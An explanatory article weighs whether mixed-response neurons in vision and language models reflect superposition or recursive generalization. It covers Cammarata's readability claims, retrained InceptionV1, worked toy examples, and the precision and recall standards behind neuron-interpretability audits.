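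The template picture shows how this can happen. Suppose the neuron's template points at "diy", and "iy" and "do it yourself" lie on opposite sides of it, each with a cosine of 0.8 to the template. Both match the template well, but their cosine with each other is only 0.28. If each had a cosine of 0.71 to the template, they could be at right angles, with nothing in common except their similarity to "diy".

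Gradient descent gives some reason to expect a neuron's new triggers to be related to its old ones. A ReLU has a slope of 0 below its threshold, so an input that leaves the neuron silent doesn't change the neuron's weights. The neuron can therefore learn a new trigger only through inputs that already activate it. "diy" contains "iy", and "do it yourself" presumably appears in many of the same texts as "diy". But the overlap can also be accidental, because a neuron with random starting weights fires on inputs that have nothing in common, and training could strengthen its response to several of them.

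Cammarata also thinks that people often call a neuron polysemantic because they don't yet understand it. In passages that thezvi quotes, he lists five reasons why a neuron might have no good explanation yet: bad tools, bad explanations built on them, a network that learned poorly, recursive generalization, and superposition. In one large language model he found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and strings of base64 in web addresses. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali and found "pr" words in both.

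People can find a link between almost any two things, so an account that allows chains of similarity needs a check that doesn't depend on ingenuity. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. One possible check is to save copies of a network as it learns and record when each trigger appears. If Cammarata is right, new triggers should grow out of old ones, and their order should make sense. Cammarata first described the idea in a subsection of the 2021 paper on multimodal neurons, before he had watched neurons grow. He has since done so, and reports that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked.

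### A network with too few neurons

The two explanations make different predictions about a network that has more things to represent than neurons. For example, a layer of four neurons might have to represent three vehicles and three breeds of dog. Four neurons form six pairs, so under superposition each thing could have its own pair. The active pair would then identify any thing that appeared alone. Each neuron would respond to a largely arbitrary set of three things.

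Generalization would produce coarser neurons instead. One might respond to all three vehicles and another to all three dogs. Both would be easy to describe, but the layer would lose the differences within each group unless the other two neurons could represent them. In Cammarata's example, a small network has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger network has several more specific car neurons in its place.

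Most of the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained could not have shown this second outcome, because their features were independent random numbers that formed no categories, and the error measure scored each feature separately. The correlated features that some of the networks stored side by side are closer to the car neuron than to an arbitrary mixture, because a single template can match them all.

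The outcome in a real network probably depends on what its training rewards. If the network has to give taxis and vans different labels, merging them lowers its accuracy, so training favors keeping the distinction even if this causes some interference.

### Retraining InceptionV1

InceptionV1 is a natural place to test this, because much of the early evidence for superposition came from it. One of its neurons, which responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, became the standard example of polysemanticity. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer.

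The network was built before batch normalization and similar techniques made deep networks much easier to train. Batch normalization keeps neurons' scores in a useful range during training. Cammarata argues that problems with the architecture made the later layers overflow, and that weak tools made those layers look even less coherent. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, using newer architectural improvements of the kind designed to help deep layers learn. He now judges 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer to be easily interpretable.

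The retrained network's more legible neurons are the best evidence in the essay against the idea that networks mix features because they run out of neurons. That network had no more neurons than the old one and learned from the same images, so a shortage of neurons should have mixed its features just as much. Better tools can't explain the whole difference, because retraining the original architecture still produced messy deep layers. When Cammarata followed the least legible neurons in those layers through training, he found them growing into nearby concepts.

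He also trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable, though the smaller ones had coarser neurons. If size means the number of parameters, which grows roughly with the square of a layer's width, the widest version would have about 17 times as many neurons per layer as the narrowest, which is still a large range for testing a hypothesis about a shortage of neurons.

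The weak point is that the 99–100% figure is Cammarata's own judgment, and the summary of the essay describes no scoring rubric or outside raters. Readers can partly check the claim because he has put the network online. Blind tests of another modern vision model were less favorable. In the experiment by Colin and colleagues, volunteers did no better with the neurons of ResNet50, which uses batch normalization, than with those of VGG16, an older design without it, though the two networks differ in many other ways.

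InceptionV1 may also be too easy a case. It sorts images into 1,000 classes, and at its original size its last layer has 1,024 neurons, enough for one per class. The smaller versions are a better test, but even they have far fewer things to tell apart than a language model does.

### From images to language

A language model has to handle names, phrases, facts and rules of grammar in many languages, which is the situation superposition was meant to explain. The "social security" neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found illustrate the difficulty, since they also fired on many unrelated phrases. Finding readable neurons in a vision model doesn't show that the "social security" neurons have a hidden theme.

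Cammarata therefore relies on separate audits of language models, including the audit of Qwen3-32B on which he bases his 90% estimate. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and promises more detail in a companion paper.

He calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary. He revised the essay on 30 October. The new version clarifies that the cat-and-car neuron still detects cats and cars, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. IBTimes UK reports that Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

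Cammarata's employer, Goodfire, has a stake in whether networks are easy to understand, because its methods would be worth more if they were. The company studies models' internal workings to retrain the models and extract scientific findings from them. Investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February, according to SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026).

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. It covers Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. Cammarata is one of the five authors. The abstract reports no results for Kimi K3.

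Tigges and colleagues first found that most neuron activity has little effect. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the mixture-of-experts layers to zero each time the model ran, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. However, in 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues estimated that error falls roughly with the 0.05 power of training compute, so the same increase would be expected from training with a little over half the compute. Tigges and colleagues also devote a section to restoring the model's reasoning with double-negative activations, which suggests that the cut damaged reasoning more than the average error indicates. In OLMo, the "again" neuron's most readable behaviour appeared when both of its scores were negative.

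This finding makes neurons easier to study, because a description of the strong activations covers most of what affects the output. It does less to settle the dispute about superposition, because superposition also requires features to be rare, and a neuron shared by several rare features could be weakly active most of the time too.

Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron's strong activations and which later ones use its output, then grouped those activations into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The modes describe a neuron's role in the computation, and the researchers treat similarity between the texts that activate it as secondary. Two texts on unrelated subjects can therefore belong to the same mode if the model uses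 the neuron in the same way for both. This is a reasonable way to study a mechanism, but raters in 2023 applied a different standard.

Finally, they had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. Using only a neuron's description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since a neuron that fires on only some passages about Colorado will look like a general Colorado detector if none of the random passages mention the state.

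A harder test used the description to simulate the neuron's activation token by token. The researchers removed the neuron and put the simulated values in its place. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions also let the agents write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture what increases a neuron's activation, though not everything else it responds to.

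The paper's conclusion is more moderate than the essay's title. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but they claim that a neuron's important activations have a small number of functions, which a short description can cover.

Some support has come from outside Goodfire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of its inputs did not reveal the connection, but its output did, because the neuron promotes the token "John" in both cases. Its activation is negative, so it adds the reverse of its output column, and a reader who looked only at the column would get the sign wrong.

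A neuron's output column could also blend two concepts, so that the neuron added both every time it fired. Many neurons in Elhage and colleagues' network for absolute values had blended outputs. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is evidence against arbitrary mixing in the outputs, but a neuron could still respond to unrelated inputs at different times. "John" is an example, since the program and the Gospel share only a name.

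Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that neurons were also useful in practice. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

All of these language models have weights that anyone can download. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to both of Goodfire's publications, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the same techniques work on their closed models, whose architectures are secret. Even so, testingthewaters expects at least some of the work to carry over.

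## Whether mixed responses are evidence of superposition

Both sides of the dispute accept that many neurons respond to several things that look unrelated, but they disagree about why. Anyone can observe these mixed responses by collecting the inputs that activate a neuron. Superposition is one explanation for them. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Zoom In* that these polysemantic neurons seem to result from superposition. Several other causes would produce neurons that look the same.

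### Two features turned by 45 degrees

Take again the layer of two neurons whose features A and B lie along the diagonals:

a = (0.71, 0.71) and b = (0.71, −0.71)

These directions are the two neuron axes rotated by 45 degrees. Their dot product is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so they are orthogonal.

| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Readout along a | Readout along b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
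| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1.41 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 1 responds equally to A and B. Neuron 2 responds positively to A and negatively to B, and these responses cancel when both features are present. A researcher would call both neurons polysemantic, yet the layer has only two features in two dimensions, and the readouts along a and b are perfect. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by the directions of the features rather than by what the neurons respond to.

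A ReLU damages this arrangement, but how strongly that pushes the features onto the neuron axes depends on how often A and B occur together. If only one is present at a time, the layer outputs (0.71, 0.71) for A and (0.71, 0) for B, and later layers can still tell them apart. Confusion arises only when both are present. Two independent features that each appear in 1% of inputs appear together in about one in 10,000, so few training inputs cause this confusion. Rare features could therefore stay unaligned with the neuron axes for a long time, even in a layer with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

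### Other causes of a mixed neuron

A neuron can also look mixed because it is one step in a calculation. Suppose a network has to work out the area of a rectangle from its width x and height y. Plain neurons can't multiply two inputs, but

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

and a few thresholded neurons can approximate each square. For a rectangle 3 wide and 1 high, the formula gives (16 − 4) / 4 = 3. The neurons that build up (x + y)² respond to wide rectangles and also to tall ones. Someone who thought only in terms of width and height would call them polysemantic, while someone who thought of the perimeter would call them clean.

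The discussion below the essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* includes a related point, that whether features are directions and whether people can understand them are independent questions. A network might use understandable features in a format more complicated than a direction, or it might use directions whose meaning is very hard to grasp.

A neuron can also come to respond to several features by chance. Suppose that each of 100 features ends up on whichever of 1,000 neurons started with the largest weight for it. The features form 4,950 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing on the same neuron, so about five pairs will share a neuron while about 900 neurons represent no feature. If smaller weights on other neurons distinguish the two features in a pair, the sharing raises the loss only slightly, and training is unlikely to undo it. In this case, called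 incidental polysemanticity, the features' directions overlap even though the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

Poor learning is different because it reduces accuracy. For example, a network might have two ReLU neurons that should handle one feature each. If the second starts with a bias so negative that no training input ever activates it, its slope is always zero and it never learns. The first neuron then has to respond to both features, even though the network is large enough to give each feature its own neuron and would do so with a better initialization. Cammarata gives this explanation for InceptionV1's late layers, on a much larger and messier scale.

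Recursive generalization is Cammarata's explanation for most of the rest. 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, illustrates it with a neuron that begins with yellow rapeseed flowers. It spreads by colour to other yellow things, by shape to round ones, by setting to dogs in flower fields, and finally to green broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli might call the neuron confused. (Or might not: rape and broccoli are close botanical relatives, which shows how easy it is to find a second link once one is looking for it.)

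Finally, the neuron may have a single job that nobody has recognised. Olah and colleagues were at first confused by neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and coarse detail on the other. These neurons, which they call high-low frequency detectors, turned out to be a simple way of finding the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

Neuroscientists run the same risk. In Harvard's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’*, Binxu Wang warns that calling a neuron a "cat neuron" because it responds to a cat can be a trap. People choose the test images, so they reflect what people expect. She and Carlos Ponce instead used the responses of neurons in the primate visual system to steer an image generator.

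### The cat-and-car neuron

The most famous mixed neuron is 4e:55, number 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1. In 2020 Olah and colleagues reported that it responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They decided that these had nothing in common, because feature visualization had produced a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and no "subtle shared feature".

Cammarata was one of those researchers. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he describes opening a grid of the neuron's images, which he had seen hundreds of times, and wondering for the first time what single thing the neuron might detect. He saw a V shape almost immediately.

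In press coverage, 高 reports that fox faces, flames, the pointed fronts of cars and V-shaped jets of water from fireboats all activate the neuron. HeadTopics adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. A dobermann's face and a snail's shell leave the neuron silent, according to Hindustan Times. 高 also reports that round faces, balls and wheels push the neuron in the negative direction. InceptionV1 uses ReLU, which turns negative scores into zero, so this push is visible only in the neuron's score before ReLU is applied.

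If the neuron detects a V, the whiskers and fur in its feature visualization need explaining. Cammarata's explanation is that the method takes shortcuts to a high activation, and that the network's training images include so many cats and dogs that the search drifts towards them and picks up details that have little to do with the neuron's main function. His team therefore forced the search to stay close to the path that activations take for real images. They also examined what suppresses the neuron most strongly, to check their interpretation of what excites it.

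This is plausible, but it doesn't make the whiskers irrelevant. As Olah and colleagues point out, everything in such an image is there because it made the neuron fire more, so whiskers must raise the activation at least a little in at least some images. The original list also included cat legs, which a V shape does not obviously explain.

Cammarata has since partly reversed position. In the version that 高 reports, the neuron recognises neither cats nor cars. In the revised essay, according to HeadTopics, it recognises both, and the V is the feature underlying them.

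### Fitting old examples and predicting new ones

A shared property is easy to find after the fact. If a researcher can think of 100 visual properties, and two random categories have a 5% chance of sharing each one, a random pair will share about five on average. Finding one property that cat faces and car fronts share is therefore almost no evidence about the neuron.

A description is better supported when it correctly predicts the neuron's response to new images. If the description were worthless and every image were equally likely to raise or lower the neuron's activation, ten correct predictions in a row would have a probability of 1 in 1,024. The pool table and the fireboat are promising examples because they have neither fur nor headlights. They are successful predictions if Cammarata chose them for their shape and then measured the response. But if he found them among images that already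 activated the neuron, they helped to form the description and can't also confirm it.

The dobermann result shows that the description is still imprecise. The breed has a long, wedge-shaped head, so a person who knew only that the neuron detects "pointy objects" might well have predicted a response. The ears or the angle of the photograph may explain the result, but then the description needs to include that detail.

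Simple drawings would make a better test. Researchers could show the network a plain black V on a white background, at various angles and sizes, and a round-faced cat photographed from the front. If the neuron carries separate cat and car features, the cat should activate it and the V should have little effect. If it detects only V shapes, the V should activate it and the cat should have little effect. The revised description is harder to test because it allows some response to both. It would have to specify how much of the response comes from the shape alone.

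Outside researchers have noticed the looseness. IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to Neel Nanda. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that the essay is little more than a hunch. "Hunch" seems too harsh for 4e:55, because a range of stimuli fit the description, but a list of stimuli can't replace predictions made in advance.

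### The car feature in the dog neurons

The second classic example is a circuit that was meant to show superposition itself. Layer mixed4c of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by looking for wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. Olah and colleagues expected the next layer to contain another car detector. Instead, the car neuron's output went to several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs. Since the network had already separated cars from everything else, they concluded that mixing them with dogs served to save neurons. A later layer can separate the two again as long as cars and dogs don't appear together.

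A made-up example with four neurons shows what that separation would require.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog facing left | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog facing right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No single neuron in this example identifies a car, but a later neuron with weights (1, −1, 1, −1) does, because it scores 2 for the car and 0 for either dog. If the dog neurons really do represent the car feature jointly, some later neuron should have weights roughly like these.

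Cammarata now says that "nothing reads that combination" and calls the circuit ordinary generalization and composition. The circuit was the only example the 2020 paper showed and the only one he ever saw, and he knows of no other published example.

According to 高, his team traced the circuit with automated agents and removed connections to see what changed. They concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and looks symmetrical. Visualizations of these neurons had shown dogs because the training images contain far more dogs than cars. Car and dog signals both pick up the label "facing forward", then continue into the circuits that classify cars and dogs respectively. thezvi quotes the essay's count of "more than a hundred of these generalized pose neurons" in InceptionV1, each for a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share.

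In both accounts, a later car neuron adds up the outputs of several earlier neurons, some of which also respond to dogs. The accounts differ on what each earlier neuron contributes. In the new account, "facing forward" is useful information by itself and has the same meaning in every later neuron that receives it. In the old account, a dog neuron's response to a car has no meaning until a later neuron combines it with the other outputs.

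Photographs of cars from different sides could distinguish between the accounts. A pose neuron should respond much more to a car from the front than to the same car from the side, while a neuron that carries part of a car feature should respond to both. InceptionV1 is also small enough for someone to check the claim that nothing uses the combination by examining every connection into the following layers. Confirming the claim would be a strong result for this circuit, but it would not rule out features hidden this way in other circuits.

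### Curve detectors missing from the neurons

Better evidence for features spread across neurons comes from the earlier layers of the same network. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five of those layers, with two to eight times as many latents as neurons. The curve detectors were a good place to look because researchers already knew them well. Together they respond to curves at most orientations, but no neuron responds to the rest.

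Gorton showed the network artificial curves of many orientations and sizes. Some latents behaved like the known curve neurons. Others responded to orientations that those neurons didn't cover, so a list of readable neurons would have left these features out.

Some of the missing detectors might be blends of their neighbours. If one neuron responds most to curves at 0° and another to curves at 90°, an equal mixture of the two responds most at 45°, even though each neuron has one clear function. This can't be the full explanation, because some readable latents involved neurons with no clear function. One such neuron, in the second layer, contributed to latents for brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrast and complex stripe patterns.

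The most direct test of a mixed neuron used one that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three latents, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a mistake and trained two more autoencoders with a higher sparsity penalty. The strongest activations became weaker for the latent that responded to both orientations and stronger for the two that responded to only one.

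This trend is less informative than it looks because the sparsity penalty alone could produce it, as it does absorption. Suppose the mixed neuron fires with one companion neuron for left-facing curves and with another for right-facing ones. Using one latent for each combination is then penalised less than using the double latent plus a latent for the companion neuron, so a higher penalty favours the single latents. The result shows that the surrounding neurons carry enough information to tell the two curves apart, but not whether later layers use that information.

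Gorton calls the study a very early report, and she picked its examples rather than sampling systematically. In two of the five layers, she also trained on only one of InceptionV1's parallel branches. Later experiments showed that many features extend over several branches, so even her dictionaries missed some. The study covers early layers, whereas the cat-and-car neuron and the dog neurons are in deeper ones, so Gorton and Cammarata could both be right about the neurons they examined.

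A feature spread over several neurons does not prove superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Even without superposition, features might lie along directions that don't match individual neurons. An autoencoder would then find features that could not be read from single neurons. The number of latents in the autoencoder can't show whether features outnumber neurons, because the researcher chooses it.

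### What would decide between the explanations

Olah and colleagues used seven kinds of evidence to argue that curve detectors really detect curves. Four concern a neuron's responses to various kinds of images. The other three concern its connections: the weights leading into it, a handwritten copy of those weights, and the later neurons that depend on curves and use its output.

Most of the evidence about mixed neurons concerns their responses, but settling the dispute requires evidence about their connections. Shi and colleagues point out that a feature people can describe well "need not be used by the network". The first test is therefore whether later layers read a feature from a combination of neurons.

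In the four-neuron example, a researcher would first look for later neurons with weights like (1, −1, 1, −1), then change the activations directly. Adding (1, 0, 1, 0) raises such a neuron's score by 2, while adding (1, 1, 0, 0), which is just as large, leaves it unchanged. If the first change makes the network more likely to answer "car" and the second does not, the network is using the combination. The "social security" neurons in Pythia would be good subjects for this test.

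The second test is whether the things that activate the same neuron are more alike than chance, as generalization predicts. A researcher could list what activates each of several hundred neurons, score how similar the items on each list are, and compare these scores with those for lists whose items have been shuffled between neurons.

The measure of similarity has to come from outside the layer. Judged by the layer's own inputs, even a random template would seem to collect related things, because any two inputs that match it have that match in common. If two inputs each have a cosine of c with the template and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other averages c². For c = 0.5 that is 0.25, which is far above zero in a space with thousands of dimensions.

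How often the things a neuron responds to occur together may be more revealing than how similar they look. Under superposition, they should occur together less often than chance, because this keeps interference low. Under recursive generalization, they should often occur together, at least in language, where "diy" and "do it yourself" appear in the same texts. Correlated features complicate this comparison, since some toy networks stored them side by side.

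| Cause of the mixed neuron | Do later layers need to read a combination? | Are the things sharing it more alike than chance? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superposition | Yes | No, unless the features are correlated |
| Features rotated off the axes | Yes | No |
| A step in a calculation | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Chance | Yes, to tell the features apart | No |
| Poor learning | They often can't | No |
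| Recursive generalization | No | Yes |
| A common property nobody noticed | No | Yes, in that property |

The two tests can show whether neurons or combinations of neurons are the better units to study, but they can't distinguish superposition from rotation or chance, because all three produce the same results. To tell them apart, researchers would have to retrain the layer at a different width. Superposition, which results from a shortage of neurons, should fade once there are enough of them. Chance collisions should fall in inverse proportion to the width, so doubling the neurons in the earlier example would leave two or three shared pairs instead of five. Rotated features could remain rotated at any width. If Cammarata is right that his retrained InceptionV1 became readable, the fact that it did so without extra neurons suggests that the original had learned poorly.

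## How much of a neuron's activity a description covers

Cammarata's claim that the retrained InceptionV1 became readable depends on what counts as a good description of a neuron. A description such as "fires on French text" can be wrong because the neuron also fires on other text or because it doesn't fire on some French text. Precision is the share of the neuron's firings that fit the description, and recall is the share of fitting inputs that make the neuron fire. Much of the disagreement about how many neurons are readable is about which of these errors to count and how strong an activation must be to count as firing.

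### Rare features and false alarms

Suppose a feature occurs on one token in 10,000, and a neuron fires on 95% of those tokens and 0.1% of the rest. In a million tokens, 100 have the feature, and the neuron fires on 95 of them. It also fires on about 1,000 of the other 999,900. Only about 9% of its roughly 1,095 firings are on tokens with the feature, even though its activity correctly indicates whether the feature is present on 99.9% of all tokens.

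Raising the threshold removes false firings but also some correct ones. The table below assumes the activations follow two bell curves of equal width, one for tokens with the feature and one for tokens without it, spaced to give the rates above. The thresholds are in standard deviations above the average for tokens without the feature.

| Threshold | Correct firings per million tokens | False firings per million tokens | Precision | Recall |
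| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 | 99 | 6,200 | 1.6% | 99% |
| 3.09 | 95 | 1,000 | 9% | 95% |
| 3.5 | 89 | 233 | 28% | 89% |
| 4.0 | 77 | 32 | 71% | 77% |
| 4.5 | 59 | 3 | 95% | 59% |
| 5.0 | 40 | 0.3 | 99% | 40% |

All six rows describe the same neuron. A researcher who looked at its 20 strongest activations would almost certainly find the feature in every one and call the neuron clean, while one who sampled from all activations above 2.5 would find the feature in about one example out of 60 and might see no pattern.

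### A chess network

Allen (2021), in *Neural Networks and Denotation*, used a score of this kind to define what neurons stand for. A set of neurons "denotes" a property, with threshold t, if a second model can detect the property with performance above t from those neurons' activations alone.

Allen trained a network with three layers of 128 neurons to look at a chess position and choose which piece to move. It agreed with the human player on 37% of the test positions. Allen then trained other models to work out three facts from its activations: whether White was ahead in material, whether White was in check, and whether White had too few pieces left to win. One measure of performance was the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

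F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A linear model for material advantage scored 0.86 and put large weights on just two neurons. Allen took this as a sign that those two might denote material advantage by themselves, and concluded that individual neurons denote some important properties.

The F1 score of 0.86 is much less impressive than it looks, because White was ahead in 76% of the positions. A model that always output "yes" would have a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 1, which also gives an F1 score of 0.86. The scores for the other two properties have the same problem.

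| Property | Share of positions | F1 for always answering "yes" | F1, linear model | F1, convolutional model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White ahead in material | 76% | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| White in check | 4.7% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| White unable to win | 0.06% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.13 |

The linear model predicted material with 77% accuracy, only one point better than always answering "yes". The convolutional model, a more powerful network, reached 81%. The activations therefore contain some information about material, but these scores give little reason to think that thresholding a single neuron could extract it.

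### Scoring descriptions of neurons

Researchers usually don't know in advance which property to test for, so they have to write a description first and then score it. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had a person write and score the descriptions, using examples from the whole range of activations, including weak ones. Their rubric gave up to 14 points for the rater's confidence in the description, its specificity, and how well it fitted both the activations and the tokens that the unit promoted. The median neuron scored 0, and the median latent from their sparse autoencoder scored 12.

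A human rater can't get through the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues automated the work in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They showed GPT-4 some passages with a neuron's activation at each token and asked it for a short description. Another run of GPT-4 received only the description and new passages, and estimated the neuron's activation at every token. The score was the correlation between the simulated activations s and the real activations a:

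ρ = cov(s, a) / (σₛ σₐ)

Here cov is the covariance and each σ is a standard deviation. A score of 1 means the simulation has a perfect positive linear relationship with the neuron's activity, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship.

Strong activations dominate this score, so a high score doesn't mean that the description covers most of the neuron's firings. Suppose that in 1,000 tokens, a neuron has an activation of 10 on ten tokens about the *Titanic*, 1 on 200 other tokens, and 0 on the rest. A simulation based on the description "the *Titanic*" correctly predicts the ten strong activations and predicts 0 everywhere else. The correlation is 0.93, even though the description fits fewer than 5% of the neuron's firings. Favouring strong activations is still reasonable, since a neuron's contribution to the residual stream is proportional to its activation.

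The score also depends on the choice of passages. When Bills and colleagues mixed top-activating passages with random ones, 5,203 neurons (1.7%) scored above 0.7, which corresponds to explaining about half of the variance. On random passages alone, only 732 (0.2%) did. Most tokens in random text activate a neuron weakly, so a description of the strong activations is less useful there.

Huang and colleagues (2023) applied a stricter standard to the same descriptions. They treated each one as a claim that the neuron fires on all inputs that fit the description and on no others, which requires high recall and high precision. Even the descriptions Bills and colleagues were most confident in often failed. Shilov and colleagues cite this work as a reason to treat their own automatically generated labels as only illustrative.

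A neuron can also get a high automated interpretability score while responding to very different kinds of text. *DUNE* (2026) gives three examples from a small model in Google's Gemma 3 family, with scores of 0.64, 0.79 and 0.93. The neuron with the highest score responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. The *DUNE* method split each neuron into 19 to 24 subunits, and the ones the researchers examined responded to narrower patterns, such as sports scores or cell biology.

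*NeuronScope* (2026) takes a similar approach but does not split the neuron. It sorts the texts that strongly activate a neuron into several groups and generates a separate description for each. Adding descriptions can always increase coverage, because a long enough list could name every input that activates the neuron. A coverage figure is therefore informative only when reported with the length of the description.

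### Random directions and narrow datasets

If people can find a theme in anything, a readable neuron is weak evidence that the network uses its neurons as units of meaning. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested this by comparing the held-out images that scored highest on single neurons with those that scored highest on random directions in activation space. In both a network trained on handwritten digits and one trained on photographs, the images for random directions seemed to share as much meaning as those for neurons. In one published row, every image for a random direction was a 2.

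This may happen because activations for images of the same digit tend to form a cluster, and a random direction gives some clusters higher scores than others. The direction's top ten images usually come from the highest-scoring cluster, so they look alike whether or not later layers use that direction.

Szegedy and colleagues judged similarity by eye, from only a few rows of images. Their descriptions were also flexible. They described one neuron as sensitive to an "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", and an "or" makes almost any set of images easier to describe. They point out that this kind of analysis doesn't explain how a unit behaves on the rest of its inputs.

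*Network Dissection* (Bau et al., 2017) made a more systematic comparison. It used images with pixels labelled by people with concepts such as "lamp" or "grass", and measured how much the regions where each neuron was most active overlapped with each concept. When a layer's activations were rotated into random directions, far fewer concepts had a matching detector. This is good evidence that neurons are easier to read than random directions, at least in those image classifiers. It is much weaker evidence about how much of a neuron's activity a concept covers, because a neuron and a concept counted as a match if their regions shared only 4% of their combined area.

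A second problem is that a neuron's apparent meaning can depend on the dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found this in BERT, a language model from Google, and called it an interpretability illusion. They searched several collections of text for the sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron. The sentences from one collection often had an obvious theme, but those from another could have a different theme. Weighted combinations of neurons showed the same effect. They attributed the effect partly to the geometry of BERT's activation space and partly to each collection covering only a narrow range of English.

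Suppose a neuron fires as readily on court rulings as on recipes, and on nothing else. In a collection where recipes outnumber rulings by 999 to 1, the description "recipes" has a precision of 99.9%. In a legal collection with the opposite ratio, its precision is 0.1%. Both measurements are correct, so precision should always be reported with the text it was measured on.

### From 1.7% to 90%

The best-known audits of neurons differ in almost every respect that affects the result.

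| Year | Model | What the audit counted | Standard | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | One-layer transformer | Neurons | Human rubric, 0 to 14 points | Median of 0 |
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | All neurons | Simulation score above 0.7 | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | Random sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | One main job | About 90%, plus 7% with two related jobs and 2–4% not yet understood |

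thezvi warns that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. The two audits of GPT-2 XL are easier to compare because the model is the same. Hindustan Times reports the newer figure, which Cammarata obtained with the help of current AI tools. A sample of 500 has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference. The tools and the standard both changed, though, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

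The newer standard is probably easier to meet. To score above 0.7, a description must predict activations token by token, whereas "one main meaning" is a judgment about what the activations have in common. A neuron that fires on some Canadian cities but not others could be judged to have one main meaning even if its description scores below 0.7. Running the 2023 simulation test on the 2026 descriptions would show how much of the increase comes from better descriptions.

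Qwen3-32B's lead over GPT-2 XL may be smaller when measured by neurons rather than poles. GPT-2 XL's activation function never outputs less than about −0.17, so its neurons effectively have only a positive pole. Neurons in Qwen3-32B have two poles, so if 90% of poles are clean, only about 81% of neurons may have both poles clean. That would put Qwen3-32B about 11 points ahead, rather than 20.

Architecture may also matter. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) used sparse probes to compare mixture-of-experts models with dense ones, which run all their neurons on every token. Neurons in the mixture-of-experts models were consistently less polysemantic, and the gap grew as the models used a smaller share of their experts for each token. But Cammarata found the two kinds of model roughly similar. If the probe results are right, results from mixture-of-experts models will look somewhat better than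 those from dense models such as Qwen3-32B.

An earlier audit shows how much the standard can matter. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic tested SoLU, a function that makes the neurons in a layer suppress one another. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reports that a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 35% of neurons in ordinary models and 60% in models with SoLU. Even the 35% seems high compared with the median of 0 that Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported a year later, although they studied a smaller model.

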